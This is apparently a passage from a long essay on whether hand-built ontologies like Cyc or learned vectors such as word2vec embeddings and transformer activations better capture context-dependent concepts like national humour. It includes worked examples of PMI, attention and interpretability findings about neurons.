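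Long arguments also become less reliable with each uncertain step, and faster inference does not fix this. Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc could work out that a parent who sees a daughter's first step is probably smiling, using six rules such as "people love their children". If each rule holds 95% of the time and the exceptions are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 74%. Under the same assumption, the chance that a hundred steps all hold is only about 37%, even if each is 99% reliable.

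Legg and Sarjant mention in a footnote that seminar audiences had found a sense in which Bill Gates is a parking meter, because computer users have to keep paying him. They restricted their own analysis to literal truth. The joke works only because people and parking meters are such different kinds of thing. Cyc's assertion that nothing is both lets it correctly deny that Gates is a parking meter, but the same assertion could lead it to reject the joke. A program could treat the clash as a sign that the speaker isn't being literal, much as Raskin's theory analyses a joke as two opposed scripts. It would still need the information that people resented paying Microsoft.

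Few outsiders tested Cyc. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried it in 1994, when it had about half a million rules. According to *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list message, Cyc knew that bread was food but didn't know that it wasn't a drink. The message reports no sign that Cycorp had invited another outside assessment. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Lenat told the podcast that most of the later work was adding specialist knowledge, such as facts about a particular hospital or clogged oil pipes, and that this resembled the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s with common sense underneath.

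Assessments of Cyc since Lenat's death in 2023 have differed. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in describing the world with logic, but adds that he never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, argues that machines still have to learn to represent and reason about common sense, whatever becomes of Cyc. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence. According to a summary of Liu's essay reposted by Tsai (2025) in *Obituary for Cyc*, Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by reading once it had enough facts, but this never happened.

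Liu is right that Cyc missed its main goal, and Cyc's defenders have little public evidence because Cycorp was so secretive. But this does not show that context caused the failure. Slow inference and poor understanding of English also held Cyc back, and either could have made the project fail even if every rule had been perfect.

### Three repairs that leave the context open

Builders of ontologies have long known about these problems and have several standard answers. The simplest is to let a concept have more than one parent. Shirky gives an example where this is needed. US citizens are people, and the First Amendment protects both US citizens and Nike, so a program might conclude that Nike is a person. This is correct in that area of law, where courts treat companies as people, but combined with a medical database it implies that Nike has kidneys.

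Splitting PERSON into HUMAN and LEGAL-PERSON, with Shirky under both and Nike only under LEGAL-PERSON, fixes the problem. But nothing in the original assertions showed that "person" had two senses, so somebody first had to notice the false conclusion that Nike has kidneys. Multiple parents also don't help with "you complete idiot", because putting it under both JOKE and INSULT would make it both every time someone said it.

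Default rules deal with exceptions more directly. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, a property called monotonicity. A default rule is non-monotonic: its conclusion stands until something contradicts it. In the notation that Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, the standard example is:

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

A default rule can take the form "if x is a bird, and nothing known rules out that x flies, conclude that x flies". When someone adds that x is a penguin, and penguins don't fly, the conclusion is withdrawn. Almost everything in Cyc is a default, including Lenat's example that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. The builder can write that rule without foreseeing exceptions such as heart surgery.

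Default rules address much of the qualification problem, since exceptions can wait until they matter. But the program will keep inferring that Shirky has a Brooklyn accent until somebody enters the fact that he doesn't. Defaults can also conflict. Cyc applies the more specific rule, so if most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, it concludes that Fred from Vitoria speaks Basque. Suppose that insults between friends are jokes by default, and insults in front of someone's boss are serious by default. If a friend insults you in front of your boss, neither rule is more specific. The builder has to write a third rule, and people would disagree about what it should be.

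Another fix replaces yes-or-no membership with degrees. Summers-Stay notes that a bucket of sand might count as a fire extinguisher under some conditions. Fuzzy logic could give it a membership of, say, 0.3. But a cook with a burning pan and nothing else to hand would rate the bucket close to 1, and a fire inspector would rate it close to 0, so a single number in between fits neither judgment.

Degrees of membership are also hard to combine. The usual fuzzy rule for "and" takes the lower of two scores, so a goldfish that scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.4 as a fish scores 0.3 as a pet fish, when people would put it near 1. No formula that uses only these two scores would solve this, because it would give the same result for every animal with those scores, even if only some of them are typical pet fish.

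Probabilities are more promising because they can depend on the situation. A program could store one probability that a remark is a joke when the speakers are friends, and another when those friends have just quarrelled. But the situations multiply just as the 2,400 classes of humour did, and people are poor at estimating such probabilities from memory. It is more natural to learn them from data, but then the system is no longer wholly hand-built.

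### A teasing remark in two microtheories

The microtheory is the remaining repair and the one aimed most directly at context. Yuret's *Microtheories* explains it with physics. A knowledge base can hold a naive theory and a formal one that contradict each other, provided that each is internally consistent. In Lenat and Marcus's example, Cyc can name several Jedi when asked within the context of *Star Wars*, but answers that there are none when asked about the real world.

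Microtheories answer one of Shirky's complaints. Shirky argued that if a program is told that Count Dracula is a vampire who lives in Transylvania, that Transylvania is in Romania, and that vampires are not real, it can only conclude that Romania isn't real, because it cannot cleanly separate fact from fiction. Putting Dracula in a microtheory for fiction avoids the problem. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts and could combine them to build more. Lenat and Marcus list culture as an important type of context, so microtheories should help with concepts such as national humour.

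Suppose that Tom says "you complete idiot" to Priya. A shared context, REMARKS, holds what is true however she takes it:

1. Tom's remark calls Priya an idiot.
2. A remark that calls its hearer an idiot is a put-down.

Two narrower contexts inherit both statements, and each adds one of its own:

3. In FRIENDS-TEASING, a put-down shows affection.
4. In STRANGERS-ARGUING, a put-down shows contempt.

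When asked what the remark shows, a program working in FRIENDS-TEASING combines statements 1 and 2 to classify it as a put-down, then uses statement 3 to answer "affection". In STRANGERS-ARGUING, the same steps lead to "contempt". The two answers don't contradict each other because neither context inherits from the other. In REMARKS alone, the program has no answer. This is much better than filing the remark under both BANTER and INSULT, because what the remark shows does depend on the context.

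The program still needs to know which context it is in. The builder might add a rule to choose the FRIENDS-TEASING context if the speaker and hearer are friends. Tom and Priya are friends, but she has just reversed into his car, so the builder adds an exception for hearers who have just harmed the speaker. But the dent is tiny and Tom is grinning, so he is teasing her after all, and the rule needs another exception. The exceptions that used to clutter the rules about remarks now clutter the rules for choosing a context. The choice can also be circular, because Tom's words may be the best evidence of whether he is angry, and the program cannot interpret them until it has decided whether he is.

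Cyc's builders knew that choosing a context was a problem of its own. Lenat and Marcus say that a system must be able to reason about contexts, and Cyc has rules for doing so. One of the most important questions for these rules is where the program should expect Q to hold when P is true in one context and "P implies Q" is true in another. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran reported in 2010 that even deciding which microtheory (Cyc's term for a context) a fact belonged in could take a trained ontologist several minutes.

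Shirky probably overstated the problem when he argued that checking statements against others that give their context would lead to "death by scale", since those would need a context too. A program does not have to settle every context before it answers, because it could start with a likely guess, such as teasing, and change it if Priya looks hurt. People seem to do something similar, and they also get it wrong, as the British and American readings of "with the greatest respect" showed. But the program would have to recognise that Priya looks hurt, and no microtheory supplies that ability.

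### Impossible in principle, or too much work?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that adding more rules would not solve the problem. To recognise a context, a program must pick out the features that matter, and which features matter depends on a wider context. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they are already in a situation, with a body, goals and a culture that make some things stand out. A person who has grown up among people who tease each other, for example, does not look up a rule before laughing. Dreyfus saw this background as a kind of know-how that nobody could fully write down as facts.

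McCarthy argued that even if people rely on know-how, a program might get the same results from explicit statements. Dreyfus replied that nobody had given a good reason to believe this, and the record of Cyc gives him some support.

But Dreyfus's argument cannot rule out every kind of formal rule, because a neural network on a digital computer also follows formal rules and might handle context well. The argument still supports a narrower claim, close to premise 3, that people cannot write out the background as explicit statements about named concepts.

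Critics of symbolic AI have also drawn on Newell's last lecture to argue that rules for solving a problem are useless until something has put the problem into the symbols that the rules work on. Almost anyone can fetch milk from a fridge downstairs, but a robot given the same task starts with a camera image, a grid of brightness values, and no rule about fridges applies until something has found the fridge in the image. Some critics conclude that symbolic AI could not work even in principle.

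The Tom and Priya example has the same gap. It began with the statement that Tom's remark calls Priya an idiot, but somebody had to hear the words, identify the speaker and notice the grin before that statement or any rule about contexts could apply. This is a strong objection to treating a hand-built ontology as a complete mind, but a weaker one to using it to store concepts, because a separate system that handles sight and sound can supply its symbols. A network that finds fridges in images is itself a program, so rules for finding them do exist, but people cannot write them by hand.

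The case against hand-built ontologies is therefore mainly about how much people can write, but money may not be the main obstacle. At Cyc's average of about $7 an entry, writing 20 assertions for each of the 2,400 classes from the previous section would cost about $320,000. Even if entries about humour cost ten times the average, the total would be a small fraction of what Cyc cost.

Legg and Sarjant report a test in which six people matched Cyc's concepts to Wikipedia articles, with only 39.8% agreement between them. Getting people to agree on how to describe what a Yorkshire audience found funny in 1975 would be harder, because that is much more difficult to define than Cyc's concepts. The builders would also need to revise their entries regularly as tastes changed.

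Automation reduces the labour. Legg and Sarjant's program added more than 35,000 concepts to Cyc, and human judges found that it had put 90% of them in the right place or close to it. Language models can now draft assertions on a far larger scale. But if a model drafts the rules about humour, the judgement about what is funny comes from the model's training data, and the ontology only records it. Premise 3 is about hierarchies that people build themselves, and the practical objection to those is strong. The claim that no symbolic system could capture concepts such as national humour remains unproved.

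### Where ontologies do work

Wilks (2008), in *The Semantic Web*, observes that some popular objections to ontologies are too broad. If formal description were hopeless because agreement is hard to reach, it would be hopeless for science and medicine too, and it plainly isn't. Three large ontologies in everyday use show that formal description can work.

| Ontology | What it describes | Approximate size | How it handles context |
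|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT | Diseases, symptoms and treatments in medical records | More than 350,000 concepts | Separate concepts for cases such as family history |
| Gene Ontology | What the products of genes do, and where in the cell | About 40,000 terms | A separate link from each gene product to each term, with the evidence for it |
| Wikidata | General facts, written by volunteers | More than 100 million items | Dates, sources and rankings on individual statements |

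SNOMED CT uses several of the repairs described above. It places viral pneumonia under both pneumonia and viral infection, so a search for either will find it. Context matters in medicine too, because a note that mentions diabetes may be about the patient's mother. SNOMED CT has a concept for a family history of diabetes, so the mother's disease need not be recorded as the patient's. This works because doctors need only a few familiar contexts: the patient has the condition, might have it, used to have it, does not have it, or has a relative with it.

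Shirky argued that genes could not be given a standard, universal description because biologists were still arguing about what a gene is. The Gene Ontology, which began in 1998, avoided that argument by describing what gene products do. For instance, it classes insulin as a hormone and links it to the control of blood sugar. Biologists can agree on that while disagreeing about the definition of a gene.

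Wikidata doesn't require its sources to agree. It can store two incompatible population figures for a city, each with its date and source, and leave users to choose between them. As a result, it cannot support the long chains of deduction that Lenat wanted from Cyc.

In all three cases, most of the judgements that the ontology needs already exist in medical practice, experimental results or published sources. Users also tend to ask questions that the builders planned for, such as which patients have a lung infection, so brittleness does less damage. Bergman (2008) adds the social reason that biology and medicine had communities receptive to shared vocabularies. General-purpose ontologies of the most abstract concepts had found little use outside research at that time.

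An ontology can handle meaning that depends on context if the standards for each context are written down and the program can tell which one applies. For example, the word "organic" on a box of cereal means different things in different countries because each country sets its own legal standard. An ontology can give each country its own microtheory, and the program then only needs to know where the box is on sale. With humour, however, nobody has written down the standards, and people often disagree about which one applies.

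An ontology can lose much of the detail in a description, even when the subject is well documented. Wilks discusses an example from the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, an auction catalogue's description of "a Charles II parcel-gilt cagework cup, circa 1670". She argued that hardly anything in it could be put into a formal code except that the object is a cup. Wilks replies that people restate things in other words all the time, in dictionaries, translations and summaries. This is a fair reply for a description of a cup, but a joke often stops being funny when restated.

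Some facts about British humour suit an ontology. Wikidata can record who wrote *Hancock's Half Hour*, which broadcaster made it and when it ran, because these facts can be checked against broadcasting records. A researcher could use such entries to list every British sitcom of the 1950s, but not to find out which ones a viewer in Sydney would have found funny.

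## How a concept becomes a vector

According to premise 4, vectors learned from how people use words capture what a hand-built hierarchy misses. A program records which words appear near each other in a large body of text and turns that record into a vector for each word, without anyone writing rules or assigning classes.

### Meaning from neighbouring words

This is based on the distributional hypothesis that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, which linguists proposed in the 1950s. Zellig Harris thought that the difference in meaning between two words roughly matched the difference between their contexts, and J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which both occur near words such as "eye" and "examined".

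People can learn words this way too. Someone who has never seen the word "ongchoi" (water spinach) might read that cooks sauté it with garlic, that it is good over rice and that its leaves go with salty sauces. They will probably guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar sentences.

The method also works on very crude counts. Jurafsky and Martin count words in *As You Like It*, *Twelfth Night*, *Julius Caesar* and *Henry V*. In that order, "fool" appears 36, 58, 1 and 4 times, "wit" 20, 15, 2 and 3 times, and "battle" 1, 0, 7 and 13 times. Treating each word's four counts as a vector gives "fool" and "wit" a cosine similarity of 0.93, and "fool" and "battle" only 0.09. This groups the two comic words together, although the counts don't include the information that the first two plays are comedies.

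Firth meant more by "company" than the nearest few words. He wanted linguists to study the whole situation in which people speak, but a count of nearby words captures only the parts of that situation that someone wrote down. This limits how well such counts can represent remarks like "you complete idiot", since friends who tease each other in writing rarely mention that they are friends.

### Four words, worked by hand

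To build a word vector from text, a program pairs each word with every word near it, say up to two words on either side, and counts the pairs. The counts below are invented, for an imaginary body of text with 1,000,000 pairs in which irony, sarcasm, slapstick and tax each appear in 1,000.

| | the | dry | joke | fall | pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| irony | 60 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| sarcasm | 60 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
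| slapstick | 60 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 4 |
| tax | 60 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| *expected by chance* | 60 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Raw counts make poor vectors because "the" appears near everything. The usual remedy is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the number of times two words occur together with the number that chance would produce:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ]

Here #(w, c) is the count for the pair, #(w) and #(c) are the totals for the word and its neighbour, and |D| is the number of pairs in the whole text. "Dry" appears in 2,000 pairs, so its score with "irony" is log₂ (16 × 1,000,000 / (1,000 × 2,000)) = log₂ 8 = 3. "The" scores 0 with all four words because it appears near each of them exactly as often as expected by chance.

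"Joke" and "tax" occur together less often than chance, which gives them a score of −1. Researchers often replace negative scores with 0. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, defend this by pointing out that people easily connect "Canada" with "snow" but would struggle to name words that Canada is unusually unconnected with, such as "desert". After this step, the four vectors are:

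- irony (0, 3, 2, 0, 0)
- sarcasm (0, 2, 3, 0, 0)
- slapstick (0, 0, 3, 3, 0)
- tax (0, 0, 0, 2, 4)

The cosine similarities can now be calculated from either set of numbers:

| Pair | From raw counts | From PMI |
|---|---|---|
| irony and sarcasm | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| sarcasm and slapstick | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| irony and slapstick | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| slapstick and tax | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| irony and tax | 0.71 | 0 |

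The PMI scores put the comic words in a sensible order, with irony closer to sarcasm than to slapstick. A yes-or-no hierarchy lacks these degrees of similarity. But slapstick is nearly as close to tax as it is to irony, because the program counts "fall" as the same word whether a comedian falls over or tax revenues fall. A real table has tens of thousands of columns, so one such coincidence matters much less, but every column for an ambiguous word still mixes its senses.

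### How word2vec learns the same thing

Most modern word embeddings come from prediction instead of counting. Google released word2vec, the best-known early program, in 2013. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes skip-gram with negative sampling, the training method that made word2vec popular.

Each word gets two vectors, one for when it is the centre word and one for when it is a neighbour. They start out random. When the program meets a real pair, such as "irony" with "dry" nearby, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds the results to get w · c, and turns this into a probability with the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It then adjusts both vectors to raise the probability. It also draws k random words n₁, n₂ and so on as fake neighbours, and lowers the probability for those. For each real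 pair, training therefore tries to maximise:

log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · nₖ)

Without the fake neighbours, the program could get a nearly perfect score by making all the vectors long and pointing them in the same direction. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 fake neighbours work well for small collections of text, and that 2 to 5 can be enough for large ones.

Word2vec never builds a table of counts, but Levy and Goldberg proved that it is compressing one. Suppose a pair occurs n times in the text and chance would produce it m times. During training, the program meets n real copies of the pair and about k × m fake ones. The real copies push w · c up and the fake ones push it down. The two effects balance when e^(w·c) = n / (k × m), and taking logarithms gives:

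w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

For "irony" and "dry", n is 16 and m is 2. With k = 2, the ratio is 4, so the product is 2 in base-2 units, 1 less than the score of 3 in the table.

This result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every product to take its best value independently, and in practice they are much shorter. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words from Wikipedia gives a table of about 36 billion cells, which vectors with 500 entries would approximate using about 190 million numbers. With so few numbers, training mainly fits the frequent pairs. When Levy and Goldberg compressed the table directly, using a standard method from linear algebra, the vectors were at least as good as word2vec's at judging word similarity but worse at the analogies that offset arithmetic made famous.

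Word2vec's vectors therefore contain information only about co-occurrence, so they and their sums share the strengths and faults of the small table above. Mikolov and colleagues found that adding the vectors for "Russian" and "river" gives a vector close to that of "Volga River". They explain that adding works like "and", since the words that score highest are those likely to appear near both. The sum of "British" and "humour" should therefore point towards words that appear near both, which is a reasonable first guess at the concept. But the method fails for the *Boston Globe*, a newspaper whose name has little to do with globes, so they had the program treat such phrases as single words with their own vectors.

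### One word in two sentences

When a word has several senses, a single vector for the word mostly represents the most common one. Suppose "dry" in its humorous sense appears near "joke" 10 times and never near "water", and in its literal sense appears near "water" 30 times and never near "joke". Adding these counts gives "dry" the vector (10, 30), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the literal sense but only 0.32 with the humorous sense. The sense that matters for British humour is nearly lost because it is less common.

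Language models solve this with contextual embeddings. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and the part that brings in context is called attention. A transformer starts with one fixed vector for each word, as word2vec does. It multiplies each word's vector by three tables of learned numbers to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a word, the model compares that word's query q with the key kⱼ of each word j it can draw on, including the word itself:

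weightⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing too large. The weights add up to 1. The model multiplies each word's value by its weight, sums the results, and adds the total to the vector it started with.

Attention can give "dry" different vectors in "Her wit was dry" and "Her towel was dry". In a simplified example, vectors have only two numbers, the first for comedy and the second for laundry, and "dry" starts at (1, 1) in both sentences. The value vectors are (4, 0) for "wit", (0, 4) for "towel", (1, 1) for "dry", and (0, 0) for "her" and "was". If the query for "dry" gives scores of 3 with the noun, 1 with "dry" itself and 0 with each of the other two words, softmax converts these into weights of about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. Adding the weighted values to the starting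 vector gives (4.35, 1.11) in the sentence about wit and (1.11, 4.35) in the one about the towel. The cosine similarity between the two vectors for "dry" falls from 1 to 0.48.

In a real model the vectors have thousands of unlabelled entries, and training determines the tables that produce the queries, keys and values. The model runs many sets of attention in parallel and repeats the process over dozens of layers. It also adds information about each word's position, because attention by itself ignores word order. Models that generate text read from left to right, so in "dry wit" the vector for "dry" cannot include information from "wit", and the vector for "wit" represents the combination. BERT, an earlier type of transformer, uses the words on both sides.

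Using microtheories for the Tom and Priya example required a circular choice of context. Attention avoids this problem because a transformer makes no separate choice of context. If the text mentions a grin and a tiny dent, both can change the vector for "idiot" by different amounts, and later layers can revise the result. The transformer may still get the answer wrong, and it can only use clues in its input, but nobody has to write a list of exceptions.

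### Are concepts vectors?

Contextual embeddings show that vectors can represent how a word's meaning changes from sentence to sentence. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, by Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, makes the bolder claim that human concepts are vectors. Psychologists have several theories of concepts, each of which fits some of the evidence, and Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors can fit all of it.

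Typicality is the easiest case, because a vector space can place "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. Definitions are harder because they are strings of words, not vectors. But language models can represent words and phrases in the same space, and researchers have trained systems to write a definition from a word's vector and to find the vector that fits a definition. On this view, people can produce a definition from a concept when asked, without needing to have it stored.

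Vectors also suit concepts that people make up on the spot, such as "things to take from your home in a fire". People have no ready-made class for these, yet they quickly agree on which examples are good. A language model can compute a vector for the phrase as it does for a word. When researchers used an image-captioning network to search for improvised umbrellas, it returned pictures of animals sheltering under leaves or mushrooms. The ontology for humour seemed to need 2,400 classes, but a language model does not have to store "British slapstick of the 1970s for a family audience" in advance, because it can compute a vector for the phrase when somebody uses it.

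The argument also explains how a list of numbers can mean something. A computer that handles only whole numbers can represent the fraction a/b as the pair (a, b), as long as it adds pairs by the rule (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd). Under this rule, (1, 2) + (3, 4) = (10, 8), which is the correct sum of a half and three quarters. The 2 in (1, 2) is a denominator only because the rule uses it as one. Piantadosi and colleagues think that vectors get their meaning in the same way, from their relations to other vectors and from what the system does with them. This suits concepts that people define through one another, such as British and American humour.

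One objection is that no single model has all these properties at once. Language models learn vectors that are close together for similar words. Vector symbolic architectures, which handle logical structure best, usually need vectors at right angles to each other so that the program can combine several and still tell them apart. The vectors for "irony" and "sarcasm" cannot be both close together and at right angles. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people store one set of vectors and transform it differently for each task, but they leave the details to future work.

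The claim may also be too easy to satisfy. Vectors with the right operations can carry out any computation, so unsurprisingly they can reproduce every property of human concepts. Newell and Simon's symbol systems can do the same. Piantadosi and colleagues reply that vectors are more plausible because they resemble patterns of activity in neurons. This is a fair reason to prefer vectors as a theory of the mind, although they concede that nobody knows which features of the brain a vector's entries would correspond to.

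Others object that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things words refer to. But text does carry some information about how things look and sound. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, rated how alike colours or musical pitches are, and its ratings agreed closely with people's and reproduced the circular arrangement of colours. It is less certain that text also captures the timing of a deadpan line or the look on Mr Bean's face, and models that learn from images and sound as well may capture these better.

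Premise 4 requires only that learned vectors preserve how meaning varies by degree and context, and there is good evidence that they do. It does not depend on settling what human concepts are.

### How distributed are the representations?

Superposition is an extreme form of distributed representation, in which a network stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but a network could use five directions, spaced 72 degrees apart, to store five concepts in two numbers. If only the first concept is present, the reading along its direction is 1 and the reading along either neighbouring direction is 0.31, which is easy to ignore. If the first and third concepts are both present, their readings fall to 0.19, while the reading for the absent second concept is 0.62.

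Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at the same time. It also works far better in many dimensions, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are usually within about a degree of perpendicular. A network can fit a very large number of such directions into its vectors, with a little interference between them.

For several years researchers thought superposition explained why neurons were so hard to understand. In each layer of a transformer, the neurons come after attention. Each one computes a weighted sum of the entries in a word's vector, which determines how strongly it responds, or "fires", and then adds a proportional output to that vector. Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts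 of cars.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate these mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a vector x from the first one and rewrites it as a much longer list of features, f, most of which are 0:

f = ReLU(Ax + b), with x ≈ Df

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and A, b and D are learned. Training minimises |x − Df|² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of x, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. If the method works, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. But the features belong to the second network, which only approximates the first, and the usual quality scores can be similar for a trained network and one with random weights.

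### Do neurons have one job?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the neurons were easier to understand than this history suggested. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire examined Alibaba's open language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these responses have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of neurons, using weaker tools.

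Cammarata helped establish the older view but now thinks its key example was a mistake. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a network that seemed to store its representation of cars across neurons for dogs, from which later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. Much of what looks like an arbitrary mixture may come from gradual growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Smaller image networks had neurons for broad concepts such as cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

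The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or several. Counting jobs requires first deciding what a single concept is, and builders of ontologies face the same difficulty.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases.

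Facts are still usually spread across neurons, and Shone and Dunlap typically had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses in the specialised blocks of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that some neurons serve several unrelated functions.

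*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of 23 open models, with the rise in error kept to the same 2.9%. For each word or piece of a word, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The post does not test whether each neuron has a single function.

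These results fit together if superposition occurs in some parts of a transformer but not in others. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the vector that passes from layer to layer, where the need to save space is greatest, but not in the neurons, where interference would do too much damage. In the Llama model that Shone and Dunlap studied, that vector has 4,096 entries, but more than 450,000 neurons across all the layers add to it, so their outputs cannot all be at right angles and some must overlap.

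Representations in language models are therefore only partly distributed. Each text involves thousands of neurons, and each neuron helps represent many different texts. But most neurons seem to have a role that people can describe, which makes them more like symbols than the connectionists' picture of overlapping patterns would suggest. They still differ from the symbols in an ontology, because they activate to varying degrees and nobody wrote them. An ontology would also give the password cracker and the evangelist separate symbols, whereas in the model one neuron responds to both because they share a name.

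None of this applies directly to word2vec, because the individual entries in its vectors usually have no clear meaning. The neurons that researchers have described in most detail tend to stand for names, phrases and things, such as the *Titanic*, which are much easier to label than a style of humour. If a model represents British humour, it probably does so through many neurons, some for Britain, some for irony and some for particular comedians and programmes.

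## What humour looks like in embeddings and language models

Premise 4 is that vectors learned from how people use words capture what a hand-built hierarchy misses in concepts like national humour. Researchers have looked for humour in word vectors, located national culture inside a language model, and tested many models on jokes. None of this work measures British humour directly, but all of it bears on the premise.

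### Funny words

People partly agree on which single words are funnier than others. In 2017 Engelthaler and Hills published average funniness ratings for 4,997 English words, each rated by about 35 people. Gultchin, Patterson and colleagues (2019), in *Humor in Word Embeddings*, tried to predict these ratings from word2vec and similar embeddings, which represent each word as a vector of 300 numbers. Their formula multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The 300 weights define a direction, and words whose vectors extend further in that direction get higher predicted ratings.

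They fitted the weights on nine tenths of the words, predicted the ratings of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every word had a predicted rating. The predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.675 for word2vec and 0.730 for the best vectors trained on web pages. The higher correlation means that the formula accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings (0.73² ≈ 0.53). Nobody had trained the vectors on humour, so this is good evidence that ordinary word use partly reflects what people find funny.

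Average ratings hide differences between people, so Gultchin and colleagues also ran their own survey. After narrowing 120,000 words and phrases to the 216 funniest, they had 1,678 people in the United States choose among them. Each person picked 36 favourites, then the best six of those, then the best one. The researchers averaged the vectors of each person's chosen words to get one vector for that person's sense of humour.

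To test these vectors, they took pairs of people who had each passed over the other's winning word in the first round, as 60% of all pairs had. A program then had to work out whose winner was whose from the other words they had chosen. If r₁ and r₂ are the two people's averages and v₁ and v₂ are the vectors of the two winning words, the program gives word 1 to person 1 when:

(r₁ − r₂) · (v₁ − v₂) > 0

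The program gives word 1 to person 1 if the difference between the people's vectors points roughly the same way as the difference between the words' vectors. With the invented vectors r₁ = (3, 1) and r₂ = (1, 2) for the people and v₁ = (2, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1) for the words, both differences are (2, −1) and their dot product is 5, so person 1 gets word 1. The program was right for 68.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 65.0% with only five words from each person, and 78.1% for pairs whose choices did not overlap.

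When Gultchin and colleagues sorted the people into five clusters by these vectors alone, the clusters differed in age and sex. Women made up 53.4% of all participants, 70.3% of a cluster that favoured words such as "gobbledegook" and "kerfuffle", and 35.2% of a younger cluster that favoured sexual words. A third cluster, with an average age of 42, liked insults and very informal words.

The only comparison between nations used people's ratings, not the vectors. Raters in the United States found "codswallop", "kerfuffle" and "gobbledegook" much funnier than raters in India did, while the Indian raters preferred "gigolo", "guppies" and "muumuu". Some of these differences are probably due to familiarity with the words. The study had no British raters, though "codswallop" is a British word.

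These results support premise 4 in one important respect, because the vectors extended a person's taste to new words by degree without anyone having to write down what it consisted of. But the taste came from that person's choices, and the embedding only supplied a space in which to generalise from them. An embedding without any British people's choices might not contain their sense of humour at all.

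Single words are also very different from jokes. The closest a single word comes to Raskin's clash of scripts is a mismatch between its parts, as in "hippocampus", which seems to contain a hippo and a campus. This was the feature word2vec's vectors predicted worst, with a correlation of about 0.2, compared with more than 0.5 for whether a word is insulting. Vectors that also use the letters inside words predicted it better.

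### British culture inside a language model

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, looked for national culture in Google's open language model Gemma-2-9B. They collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries. About half came from a collection that another team had extracted from the web. GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, which covered subjects such as food, customs, values and celebrations, but not humour.

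They removed country names and other obvious clues, then ran the statements through Gemma and recorded its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, to name the country each statement described. The probe reached a macro-F1 of 53.2%, compared with 4.5% by chance. A country's F1 combines the share of the probe's guesses for that country that were right with the share of the country's statements it found, and macro-F1 averages these scores with every country counting equally.

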